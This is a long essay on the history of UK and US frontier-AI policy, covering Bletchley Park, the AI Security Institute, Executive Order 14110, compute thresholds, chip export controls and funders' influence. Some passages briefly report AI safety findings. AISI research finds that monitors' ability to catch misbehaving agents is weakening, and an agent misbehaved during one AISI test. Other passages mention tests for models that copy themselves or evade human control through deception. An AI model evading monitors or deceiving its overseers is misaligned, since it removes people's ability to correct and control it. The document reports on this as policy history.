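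The summit took place on 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park, where British codebreakers worked during the Second World War. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or accidental. The declaration was not legally binding. On the second day, a smaller group of governments and companies agreed that governments should take part in testing models before and after release, but this agreement was also voluntary.

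The participants also commissioned a scientific review under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which became the *International AI Safety Report*. The UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, its official reply to the white paper consultation, credits papers by the science department and the Government Office for Science with preparing the ground for this agreement. The review has probably lasted better than the declaration. *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026) reports that more than thirty governments nominated its advisory panel.

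During the summit the Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute (AISI), and the United States announced its own institute. Hogarth had reported that when he arrived in June, the science department employed only one researcher with experience of frontier AI. The new institute hired people from universities and AI companies, often at salaries well above the usual civil service scale. Ministers could now ask their own staff whether a model helped with a cyberattack, for example, instead of relying mostly on what the developer told them.

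AISI's weak point was access, because it had no legal right to see an unreleased model. In April 2024 Politico reported that most of the leading companies had not yet let it test one. Anthropic and OpenAI gave it that access later that year. According to Cavanaugh and Singer, by 2026 AISI was trusted enough to be the only body outside the United States with early access to Anthropic's Mythos models.

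### The charge of capture

Many people who worked on AI's existing harms thought the government had listened to the wrong experts. Two days before the summit, more than 100 trade unions, campaign groups and academics complained in an open letter to Sunak that the event shut out the workers and communities AI affected most. Their concerns included algorithms firing people unfairly and police arresting the wrong person after a faulty face match. They said companies would much rather discuss a future machine that might kill everyone than the products they sell now. They also feared that rules designed around frontier models would favour the few firms rich enough to comply.

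A related complaint was that one donor had funded both the Center for AI Safety statement that made the worry respectable and some of the experts the government then consulted. In September 2023 Politico described the influence on Sunak's plans of people linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Part of the movement puts extinction risks first, and much of its money for AI came from Open Philanthropy, a funder whose wealth comes mainly from one of Facebook's founders. Open Philanthropy had given grants to the Center for AI Safety, which the Taskforce chose as an early partner, and to the Alignment Research Center, whose testing team the Taskforce also chose.

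The government replied that it had limited the summit to frontier AI because other processes, at home and abroad, already dealt with bias, misinformation and lost jobs. Supporters of the institute's work also denied that it was all about the distant future. One witness told a House of Commons committee that this was "not a doom and gloom story". The witness's first worry was public safety, because anyone could get hold of very powerful capabilities, including people who wish Britain harm. The witness then raised the dangers of handing economic and social processes to AI.

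The critics are right that a small, like-minded group supplied much of the advice. Haas would call it an epistemic community, and the government chose to consult it more than the lawyers, unions and social scientists who also study AI. It is harder to show that anyone lost protection as a result. Ministers had already declined in the white paper to legislate against biased or faulty AI before Sunak took up extinction risk, so his interest did not displace a bill. It did take up money and attention that the critics could reasonably have used.

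The commercial part of the charge is also only partly convincing. By the end of 2023, a government laboratory was examining the companies' products, which they are unlikely to have lobbied for. But they faced no new law, and voluntary testing was probably the least burdensome form of oversight they could have hoped for.

### Labour and the missing bill

Labour won the election of July 2024 after promising binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. That month the new government said in the King's Speech, which sets out its programme, that it would seek to establish suitable legislation. If such a law had passed, AISI's findings could have had legal consequences for developers.

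The bill did not appear, and in February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed it to stay close to Donald Trump's new administration, which opposed such regulation. That month Peter Kyle, then science secretary, renamed AISI the AI Security Institute. He said it would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons and cyberattacks, and would not deal with freedom of speech. The initials and most of the work stayed the same, but the institute gained a team on criminal misuse, including fraud and images of child abuse, which brought some present harms into its remit as security issues.

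Andy Burnham succeeded Keir Starmer as prime minister in July 2026. Pressure for a law grew that autumn, after a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a warning about extinction and reports emerged of AI agents attacking government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) describes how Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, resisted that pressure at Labour's conference. He would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", because he claimed Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence. He said the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there.

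John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, told Tech Policy Press that Narayan was overstating the law. A developer who trains on unlicensed material risks a civil claim from its owner, but that is different from a ban on training. A larger problem with the minister's argument is that few people expect a British company to build superintelligence in the next few years. The models that worry AISI come from abroad, and a rule about what happens in British data centres would not apply to them.

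### How a finding reaches a minister

AISI's work on monitoring is an example of what the institute can tell ministers that companies might not. Developers cannot guarantee how an AI agent will behave, so they often use a second model to watch it and block harmful actions. The monitor may read the agent's actions, the reasoning it writes as it works, or both. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as monitorable to the extent that a monitor can catch it doing something undesirable.

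In May 2026 the institute predicted that such oversight would get harder. Its researchers then tracked the relevant properties in each frontier model they tested before release. On 2 December Taylor and colleagues reported that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than they had expected. They also noted that an agent had misbehaved during one of AISI's tests. A single company could have reported a similar result for its own models, but AISI could compare models from several companies and had made its prediction beforehand.

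A result like this can reach Downing Street in several ways. The institute is part of a government department, so its directors can brief ministers directly, and one of its staff also works in the prime minister's office. Markson (2025), in *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*, reports that Jade Leung replaced Clifford as Starmer's AI adviser when he left in July 2025, while remaining AISI's chief technology officer. She had earlier led governance work at OpenAI. Leung divided her week between the two offices and reported to both the prime minister and the science secretary. Few scientific advisers can take research findings so directly to a country's leader, although her job also included helping Britain to profit from AI.

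The clearest example of a warning reaching a prime minister came at the end of November 2026. In their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), the institute's two directors warned about companies using AI to build their next models. One of them, Henry de Zoete, had advised Sunak. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, released with the letter, explains that more capable AI can do more research, which in turn produces more capable AI. If this loop runs without people, the result is recursive self-improvement, and progress could outpace the testing of safeguards.

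Burnham received the letter on Sunday 29 November. The next afternoon he read from it to the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of Commons committees (transcript in Byrne, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). The directors were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". The Straits Times's *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) adds that AISI saw "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they would work on more powerful systems.

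The warning was less cautious by the time it reached the public. Although Burnham read the directors' caveat aloud, the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) quotes him as saying that the world "is approaching a dangerous tipping point", with no mention of uncertainty. AISI's primer notes that there are reasons why progress could slow down as well as speed up. Politicians need a plain message, and an evaluator who wants action may not object. But a citizen who hears the prime minister learns less about the strength of the evidence than Burnham did.

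The letter probably did not change Burnham's mind by itself. He came to the committee the day after receiving it with four principles ready: human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks, and keeping AI a force for good. He also had plans for a cabinet committee on AI and an international "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. Officials usually need more than a day to prepare all that. He had promised in September to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda, and he had spoken to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on the Saturday, before the letter was sent. The week before, the work and pensions ministry had suffered an attack that he thought AI had assisted.

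When MPs asked Burnham what had influenced him, he named the companies, AISI and other leaders. Liam Byrne, who was questioning him, thought the four principles echoed a report his own committee had published a fortnight earlier, though a committee has an interest in believing that it influenced a prime minister. The letter may have mainly given Burnham's position more authority. A prime minister who quotes his own testing institute is much less open to the charge of doing companies' bidding than one who repeats what two company chiefs told him on the telephone. Burnham credited Sunak with founding the institute.

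The tone, at least, had changed. Khan (2026), in *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI*, recalls that Burnham once needed persuading to have a cabinet minister for AI at all. But Khan also points out that principles are not laws, and Burnham only asked the companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with evaluation. That leaves the institute short of evidence on the subject of its letter, since much of what anyone knows about AI building AI comes from the companies doing it. Byrne complained to Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe.

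A week later Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, ruled out a British law. He told the BBC that legislating could cut Britain off from the newest models, Constantin (2026) reports in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could'*. He may be right, since Britain is a modest market and the leading developers are American. But AISI also depends on those developers' goodwill. Ministers have their own test results because companies choose to let AISI test their models. If a result is bad, a government that fears losing access to new models has little to threaten the company with.

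## The Biden White House, 2022 to 2025: advisers turn a concern into rules

Rishi Sunak took up extinction risk within weeks, with the help of a few people who could reach him directly. In Washington the argument came earlier, through the staff. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Joe Biden's administration had already restricted China's access to the chips that train large AI models. Over the next two years it got promises from the leading companies, ordered them to report on their largest models, set up a testing institute and wrote a national security policy for AI. The officials who did this work had quite different worries, and a person could defend most of what they did without having a view on superintelligence.

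### The advisers

Ben Buchanan, who became Biden's special adviser on AI, came from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank. In a 2020 paper, *The AI Triad*, he described modern AI as the product of algorithms, data and computing power, or "compute", and argued that the right policy depends on which of these matters most. Algorithms and data are easy to copy, but advanced chips are physical objects that only a few companies can make. If compute matters most, a government can therefore have considerable influence over AI by controlling chips.

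The introduction to ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* credits a small White House team with seeing the importance of compute and scaling laws before the rest of the world. Scaling laws are measured patterns in how predictably a model's errors fall as its developer adds compute and data. If they hold, a government can slow a rival by withholding chips, and it can guess which models will be powerful before anyone has tested them. The chip controls rely on the first idea and the later reporting rules on the second.

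Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, had once worked at Nick Bostrom's institute in Oxford. He held several senior White House posts between March 2021 and June 2022. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports, based on released government records, that Matheny hired Buchanan. Tarun Chhabra, who ran technology policy at the National Security Council, and Saif Khan, who worked on chips there, had also been at CSET.

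Other senior officials came to AI from different backgrounds. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, was thinking about China. In a speech in September 2022 he said that the United States had been content to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but that in advanced chips it now needed "as large of a lead as possible". This is the looser form of the race argument. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, had worked on privacy and children's use of technology at Common Sense Media, a campaign group. Arati Prabhakar, who became head of OSTP in October 2022, had run both the Pentagon's advanced research agency and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards within the Commerce Department. She has described showing Biden ChatGPT in the Oval Office.

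### Chips first

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell China the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The rule covered chips that combined high processing power with fast connections to other chips, because training a large model requires linking thousands of them. The department gave military modernisation, weapons of mass destruction and human rights abuses as its reasons, and did not mention AGI.

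Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, soon offered Chinese customers a version with a connection just slow enough to fall outside the rule. A year later the department dropped the connection test and restricted those chips too.

According to the Washington Examiner, Semafor called Buchanan one of the key architects of the chip controls, and the dates support this. He had published his argument about compute two years before the rule, and he was working in the White House while officials prepared it. But Donald Trump's first administration had already cut the Chinese company Huawei off from advanced chips in 2020, and Sullivan's reasoning depended only on a general rivalry with China, so some new restriction was likely even without Buchanan. His group probably contributed the choice of target, the clusters of chips that train large AI models.

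### Promises from the companies

ChatGPT brought the subject to the president himself. On 4 May 2023 Kamala Harris, the vice-president, met the heads of Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic at the White House. Sullivan, Reed and Prabhakar attended, and Biden dropped in to tell the four men that their work had "enormous potential and enormous danger". Three of the four companies were also represented at Downing Street three weeks later, either by the same person or through a subsidiary.

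On 21 July seven companies, the four from May with Amazon, Meta and the start-up Inflection, made eight voluntary commitments. They promised that before releasing a model they would have people inside and outside the company attack it to find dangerous behaviour, a practice known as red-teaming. They also promised to share information about risks with governments and one another, guard the files that contain a trained model, and develop ways to mark AI-generated pictures and sound. The tests were to include whether a model could help with biological weapons, find software flaws or copy itself. The test for self-copying comes directly from the argument about loss of control, since a system that can copy itself is harder to switch off.

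Nobody could enforce these promises. They also applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, with GPT-4 and a few others as the benchmarks. A company could reasonably say it didn't know in advance whether the promises would cover a new model.

### What Biden saw

The fullest account of how Biden learned about AI is an Associated Press report, *Biden signing new AI order* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023), which describes months of meetings before his staff drafted an executive order. His cabinet and his council of science advisers each discussed AI twice. In June he met campaigners in a San Francisco hotel and told them to take as long as they needed. A Nobel Prize-winning physicist told him how AI might help explain the origins of the universe, and another scientist showed him how it could model extreme floods.

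Reed said that the president was "as impressed and alarmed as anyone". Biden had seen fake pictures of himself and his dog, and had heard software turn three seconds of somebody's voice into an invented conversation. According to Boak and O'Brien, worry about such fakes led him to give priority to labelling AI-generated material. He also thought the government had acted too late on social media. His chief of staff, Jeff Zients, recalled him saying that the government could not move "at a normal government pace" this time.

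Reed also said he had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* with Biden at Camp David, the presidential retreat, an anecdote that has become better known than any of the meetings. The film's villain is a rogue AI that sinks a submarine and kills its crew in the opening minutes. Reed said that if Biden had not already been concerned, he saw "plenty more to worry about" in the film.

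Reed was there and spoke on the record, so the viewing almost certainly happened. But he took for granted that Biden was already worried. Other outlets made the claim stronger as they repeated it. Two days after the interview, Fortune (2023) wrote that the film's villain had "helped inspire" the order, and WFMK, a Michigan radio station, called the order "partially inspired" by the film. Popverse, an entertainment site, was more careful, noting that Reed gave no date for the viewing and that the order had been in preparation for months.

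The film opened in July 2023, after the White House meeting with the company heads and Biden's meeting in San Francisco. The companies announced their promise to test for self-copying about ten days later, too soon for the film to have prompted it. The film may have made loss of control more vivid to the president, and perhaps kept him in the room longer on 26 October, when his aides went through the text in a meeting that was scheduled for half an hour and lasted 70 minutes. But it explains almost nothing about what the order contains. Reed was also talking to reporters about an order that the White House wanted them to cover, and mentioning a film star makes coverage more likely.

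### How a worry became a number

Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* on 30 October 2023. Most of it dealt with matters that Hogarth and Bostrom had barely touched, such as discrimination, consumer fraud, privacy, workers' rights and the government's own use of AI. Boak and O'Brien report that trade unions and civil rights groups had pressed hard for these provisions. The argument about advanced AI appears mainly in section 4 and in one of the definitions.

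The order defines a "dual-use foundation model" as a large, general model that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. It gives three examples: making it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks; and evading human control "through means of deception or obfuscation", a concern that Obama's advisers had set aside.

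This definition was hard to apply because the government wanted to hear from companies while they were still planning or training a model, when nobody could know whether it would help a novice make a weapon. The government therefore needed something companies could measure in advance, and it chose compute, following Buchanan's reasoning. Until the Commerce Department worked out better criteria, companies had to report on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), where an operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as one multiplication.

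Developers estimate the total with a rule of thumb:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it reads in training. For each token, each parameter takes part in about six operations: a multiplication and an addition when the model makes its prediction, and about four more when the training software works out how to correct the parameter.

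Training a model with a trillion (10¹²) parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text takes about 6 × 10¹² × 15 × 10¹² = 9 × 10²⁵ operations. That is 10 per cent below the threshold, so the developer need not report the model under the interim rule. With 17 trillion tokens the figure rises to 1.02 × 10²⁶, and the developer would have to report it. Nobody would expect the second model to be noticeably more dangerous than the first. Any fixed threshold has this problem, and a developer who wants to avoid reporting can stop just short of it, much as Nvidia did with its chips.

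No model publicly known in October 2023 had used 10²⁶ operations in training. By the same formula, Meta's largest Llama model of 2024, with 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, used 3.8 × 10²⁵. The threshold was based on the assumption that the next generation of models would be the first to need monitoring.

For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the order set the threshold a thousand times lower, at 10²³ operations. Even a small model of this kind can raise the concern about weapons. A model with ten billion parameters, trained on 1.7 trillion tokens, would reach the threshold.

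Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report each cluster's location and computing power. The threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations a second, with fast links between the machines. At full capacity, such a cluster could perform 10²⁶ operations in 10⁶ seconds, or about twelve days. Training runs often achieve less than half of full capacity, so about a month is more realistic. From the two rules together, the government would learn who was training a very large model and who could start training one at short notice.

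The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. Companies had to describe their training plans, how they protected the model from theft, who owned it and what red-teaming had found. Until NIST issued its own guidance, the red-teaming results had to cover biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence events, and "the possibility for self-replication or propagation". The last item closely follows the wording of the July commitments, turning a promise into a requirement.

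The order made reporting a legal duty, which Obama's council had only recommended. This was an advance, but it did not settle what the government should do with the reports. A company could have reported a model able to deceive its overseers and released it the next day without breaking the reporting rules.

### The number three years later

Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, so nobody knows how well the reports would have worked. There is better evidence about the order's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's training figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), he reported that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that set performance records,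 fell below the threshold.

backslashN (2026) adds in *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, that the count includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, but the formula above covers only the first stage, when the model reads text. A reply in the same discussion points out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's very largest models to have exceeded the threshold. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had put the leading models at about 10²⁷ a few days before Kaplan wrote. Both men could be right if Sacks meant only the largest models.

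If the order had survived with its computing threshold unchanged, Anthropic could have released most of its 2026 models without that threshold requiring a report on them. Those models were far more capable than GPT-4, which had originally worried the White House. This was possible because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same amount of computing. If each year they need only a third as much to reach a given level of ability, a model that took 10²⁶ operations in October 2023 would take 10²⁶ ÷ 27, or about 4 × 10²⁴, three years later. A threshold meant to cover the same abilities would have to fall at the same rate.

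Biden's staff had allowed for this by telling the Commerce Department to replace the number with proper technical conditions and to update those regularly. In September 2024 the department proposed permanent rules for quarterly reports, but it had not finished them when Biden left office. It is fairer to call the number a reasonable stopgap that nobody replaced than a mistake.

Lowering the threshold also has drawbacks. Sacks objected to a proposed threshold of 10²⁵ operations because he thought it would burden smaller developers and so help the rich laboratories. As computing gets cheaper, more firms can afford 10²⁵ operations, and a government that wants reports from all of them needs many more people to read them.

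Kaplan's figures also undermine one obvious substitute, pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed limits based partly on it. Radar Digital gives the example of three successive Claude Sonnet models that had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of abilities. The differences came from reinforcement learning. Anthropic would prefer evaluators to examine what a finished model can do, whether it can evade monitoring and how much AI contributes to building its successors. Anthropic has a commercial interest in which measure governments choose, but its first two tests are close to the definition that Biden's lawyers wrote in 2023, before they added a number to make it workable.

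### A testing institute and a secret-service memorandum

Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute in London on 1 November 2023, the first day of the Bletchley summit. The executive order does not mention an institute, but it gave NIST a long list of tasks, including guidelines for red-teaming and benchmarks for dangerous abilities. The institute, set up within NIST, did much of this work.

Harris described the dangers of AI differently from Sunak. She counted extinction among them, but argued that an older person who loses health cover because of a faulty algorithm also faces an existential threat. She wanted safety to cover "threats to humanity as a whole, as well as threats to individuals", a phrase that Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican critic, later quoted in a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024). The union leaders and academics who protested to Sunak that week would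 have agreed with much of this.

The institute's staff took the long-term argument seriously. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, was a White House economic aide who had worked on the order. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, had worked at OpenAI, founded the Alignment Research Center and written for years about how people might lose control of AI. Congress gave the institute about $10 million for 2024, far less than Britain spent. Like its British counterpart, it could not require companies to provide their models. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in August 2024 to let it test their models before and after release, and that autumn the two institutes jointly tested models from both companies.

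On 24 October 2024 Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI, the last large part of his programme. It made the AI Safety Institute the companies' main government contact for safety testing and required it to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models within 180 days. The National Security Agency would examine the risk of cyberattacks, and the Energy Department, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, would examine nuclear risks.

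Much of the memorandum concerned competition with other countries. It directed the military and the intelligence agencies to adopt frontier AI faster, and it made foreign spying on American AI companies a high priority for counter-intelligence. A companion document forbade agencies to use AI in ways that would remove people from decisions about nuclear weapons. Presenting the memorandum at the National Defense University, Sullivan said that experts disagreed about how fast AI would advance and that the government had to be ready for the whole range of possibilities.

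Sullivan and Buchanan tried to keep a lead over China while testing what American companies built and opening talks with Beijing about the risks. They could pursue both the lead and safety because no test had yet found a model too dangerous to release, so they never had to decide whether safety justified giving up part of the lead.

Biden's January 2025 order on data centres cites the 2023 order and the memorandum together as statements of a single aim, a competitive market for AI (Federal Register, 2025). His officials evidently did not divide the two into a safety document and a race document.

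### RAND, Horizon and the money behind the advice

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, the funder that critics had also complained about in London, was paying for AI fellows in Washington through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places people with technical knowledge in government. Fortune (2023), summarizing the article, reported more than a dozen fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics in the Politico article feared that the fellows would draw attention to long-term risks and away from rules that would restrain companies now.

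A second Politico article, in December, was about the role in the executive order of RAND, a large research organisation that has advised the American military since the 1940s and that Matheny had run since leaving the White House. Cruz's letter to Matheny, in the Senate Commerce Committee's files, sets out the claims that RAND staff had supplied "substantial" written drafts, especially for section 4, and that Matheny had acknowledged RAND's help days before Biden signed. The letter also says that Open Philanthropy had given RAND $16 million that year for work on the risks of advanced AI, and that Matheny sat on Horizon's board and on a trust that oversees Anthropic. Cruz added that the order contained all six recommendations that Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND researcher, had made to a Senate subcommittee in September 2023.

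RAND replied that its people had made initial recommendations on some provisions. A spokesperson later said that Matheny personally had "no role" in writing the order, Fox News reports. Both statements could be true, and neither rules out that other RAND staff wrote a good deal of the order.

Horizon says its purpose is to supply government with public servants who understand technology, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Its supporters are proud of its placement record, which worries its critics. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an assessment for donors, reports that Horizon had found posts for all its fellows and that everyone who finished the fellowship had stayed in policy work or public service. Fortune's summary called the influence covert, which is too strong, because Horizon introduces its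 fellows on its own website, on a page that Cruz's letter cites.

Alstott's testimony was probably not the source of section 4. He testified six weeks before Biden signed the order, when it had already been in drafting for months, and the companies had promised in July to test for weapons, cyberattacks and self-copying. If RAND was by then helping with the text, the testimony and the order may resemble each other because the same people worked on both. In that case RAND would still have influenced the order, but earlier and out of public view.

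Matheny's acknowledgement is fairly good evidence, because he was in a position to know and had little to gain by saying it. Cruz is much less reliable. He presents section 4 as a plan to control speech, although the reporting rules are about weapons, hacking, security and models that escape control. RAND's drafts would be better evidence than either man's word. Cruz asked for RAND's records, but in his letter he doesn't identify any sentence that RAND wrote or name anyone as the source of the 10²⁶ figure, which would be the most distinctive evidence.

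The White House would very likely have done something about advanced AI even without RAND. Buchanan already worked there and had published a theory of why compute mattered. Britain, with different drafters, chose government testing in the same months. RAND's help probably had more effect on how the rules worked, perhaps including the use of the Defense Production Act, than on whether there would be any.

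Cruz concluded that big AI companies were using friendly officials to hold back competitors. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune pays for Open Philanthropy, had invested in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021. But the reporting threshold was so high that only the richest developers, including Anthropic, could reach it, so smaller firms had nothing to report. Cruz's complaint would be stronger against a licensing system, which some people in the same network favoured but Biden never adopted.

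The chip controls support the critics' case slightly better, since Anthropic later urged Trump's administration to keep them. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that one Horizon fellow studied export controls at the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers them, and another supported work on them at a House committee. But Horizon was founded only in 2022, so its fellows can hardly explain a rule issued that October.

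CSET's role was larger. Open Philanthropy gave it $97 million between 2019 and 2021, almost all its funding, and Georgetown kept paying Buchanan while he worked at the White House. But the released documents show that the federal government repaid the university every month, so his position was quite different from that of a fellow paid by a foundation. Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff, and that Trump had hired AI experts under the same law. The newspaper concedes that donors often support people who already agree with them.

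That concession is the best reply to the charge that donors dictated policy, but it also shows how money matters. Open Philanthropy did not have to tell Buchanan what to think. It paid for an institution where people who thought about compute and national security could work for years. When the White House needed such people in 2021, Matheny, who had come from that institution, looked for them there. Researchers on workers' rights or police use of face recognition influenced other parts of the order, but no single funder had built them a comparable institution.

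### What Buchanan believed

In March 2025, six weeks after leaving office, Buchanan talked about AGI at length with Ezra Klein of the *New York Times*. He disliked the term AGI, but he expected extraordinarily capable AI quite soon, probably during Trump's presidency. In *Nobody knows what to do about AGI*, published in Understanding AI, the journalist Timothy B. Lee describes him as trying to convince "anyone who will listen" that transformative AI was likely before 2030.

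Buchanan told Klein that Biden's team had been "building a foundation" for something that would arrive after its time in office. This fits the programme, since an official who thought dangerous systems were a few years away, and that somebody else would have to deal with them, might want reports on large models, a small testing institute and a lead in chips. But he said it afterwards, when it was the most flattering interpretation available. His 2020 paper shows that he already believed compute was important, but not that he expected AGI by a particular date when he worked on the chip controls. Sullivan and Reed also had their own reasons for supporting the same measures.

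Klein was frustrated by how small the proposals seemed compared with the prediction. He wanted to know what the government should do if the most transformative technology in history was two or three years away. On jobs in particular, Buchanan had no worked-out plan. Lee similarly complained that many people want policymakers to take AGI seriously, but that it is unclear what this would mean in practice. In *Ezra Klein’s new take on AGI*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus agreed that AGI would matter greatly when it came but thought Klein was far too certain that it was close.

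Marcus's doubt is a reason for modest measures, and Buchanan could have used it to defend his own. But given what Buchanan said he believed, the administration left a lot undone. It had no agreed response to a bad test result and no plan for large numbers of people losing their work. It also relied on executive action, because Congress was only beginning to debate AI in 2023 and never passed a law on frontier models. The measures could therefore be adopted quickly, but a new president could remove them just as fast. Buchanan had been laying a foundation for the next administration, but Trump rescinded the 2023 order on the day he took office, 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

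## The second Trump administration in 2025: the argument heard as a race

Donald Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025. The Republican Party had promised to repeal it in its July 2024 platform, so nothing officials heard or read in 2025 can explain the decision. On the same day, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on reasoning problems and cost far less to use. Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry. R1 gave the new officials a vivid reason to move faster in a direction they had already chosen.

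On 23 January Trump signed a replacement, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". His advisers on science, AI and national security had to identify anything agencies had done under Biden's order that might hinder that policy, and the agencies had to suspend, revise or rescind it. The same three advisers had 180 days to write an action plan.

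That December, in *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), Trump described Biden's order as an "attempt to paralyze this industry". That is a poor description of the order's reporting rules, since no publicly known model was large enough to trigger them when Biden signed it. Trump's staff had written more carefully in July that the order "foreshadowed" an onerous regime.

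The new officials sought dominance in AI and, like Biden's advisers, expected it to transform the economy and the armed forces. But they worried more about China taking the lead, and about safety rules that would protect large companies from small ones.

### Investors in the White House

Trump's AI advisers came from the technology business, whereas several of Biden's had come from a think tank. David Sacks, the special adviser for AI and cryptocurrency, was a venture capitalist and co-host of the podcast *All-In*. Sriram Krishnan, the senior policy adviser on AI, had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that campaigned against AI regulation. Michael Kratsios, the new head of OSTP, had been chief technology officer in Trump's first term and had then worked at Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI models.

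Start-up investors tend to see safety rules as a cost that only large companies can afford. They also thought of winning in commercial terms. Krishnan measured the race by market share, meaning how much of the world's AI runs on American chips and models. By that measure, America gains by selling chips abroad, which Buchanan's group had wanted to restrict. In May 2025 the Commerce Department dropped a Biden rule that would have rationed advanced chips to most countries, and Trump announced large data centre deals in the Gulf. In *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), a commentary for the Washington think tank CNAS, Janet Egan describes a shift from restricting American technology to promoting it overseas.

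That September, Kratsios took a similar position at the United Nations Security Council, where he said the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to govern AI centrally.

### Vance in Paris

JD Vance, the vice-president and another former venture capitalist, set out the new position on 11 February 2025 at the Paris summit, a successor to Sunak's at Bletchley Park. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). He added that he had never met a breakthrough that called so clearly for the opposite of caution, and that restricting it would "unfairly benefit incumbents" and paralyse one of the most promising technologies in generations. The Washington Times (2025) quotes his best-known line, that the future of AI would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety"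 but by building power plants and chip factories.

Vance also told governments to be suspicious when a dominant company asks for safety rules, because the rules may serve the company. This weakened the warnings from company chiefs that had worked well in London and in Biden's Washington. To Sunak, a company chief who warned about extinction was an expert with inside knowledge, but Vance had a reason to discount the same warning.

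Vance's caveat that safety concerns do not all "go out the window", quoted in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (Hodges, 2025), got less attention. The dangers he described in most detail came from people. He accused authoritarian regimes of using stolen AI for spying, propaganda and military advantage (Grabien, *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*), but did not discuss systems that escape control. He accepted that AI would be revolutionary but promised that it would never replace human beings, so he still thought of it as a tool and had little reason to fear losing control of it.

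Deseret News (2025), citing Reuters, reports that Vance refused to sign the summit's closing statement. Britain did not sign either. Adamson and Madhani (2025) saw a three-way rift in which the United States wanted few rules, Europe wanted more, and China was expanding AI through state-backed companies.

### Three texts and their readers

Three long texts about superintelligence circulated in Washington around this time. Rivalry with China is central to all three, but their recommendations are quite different.

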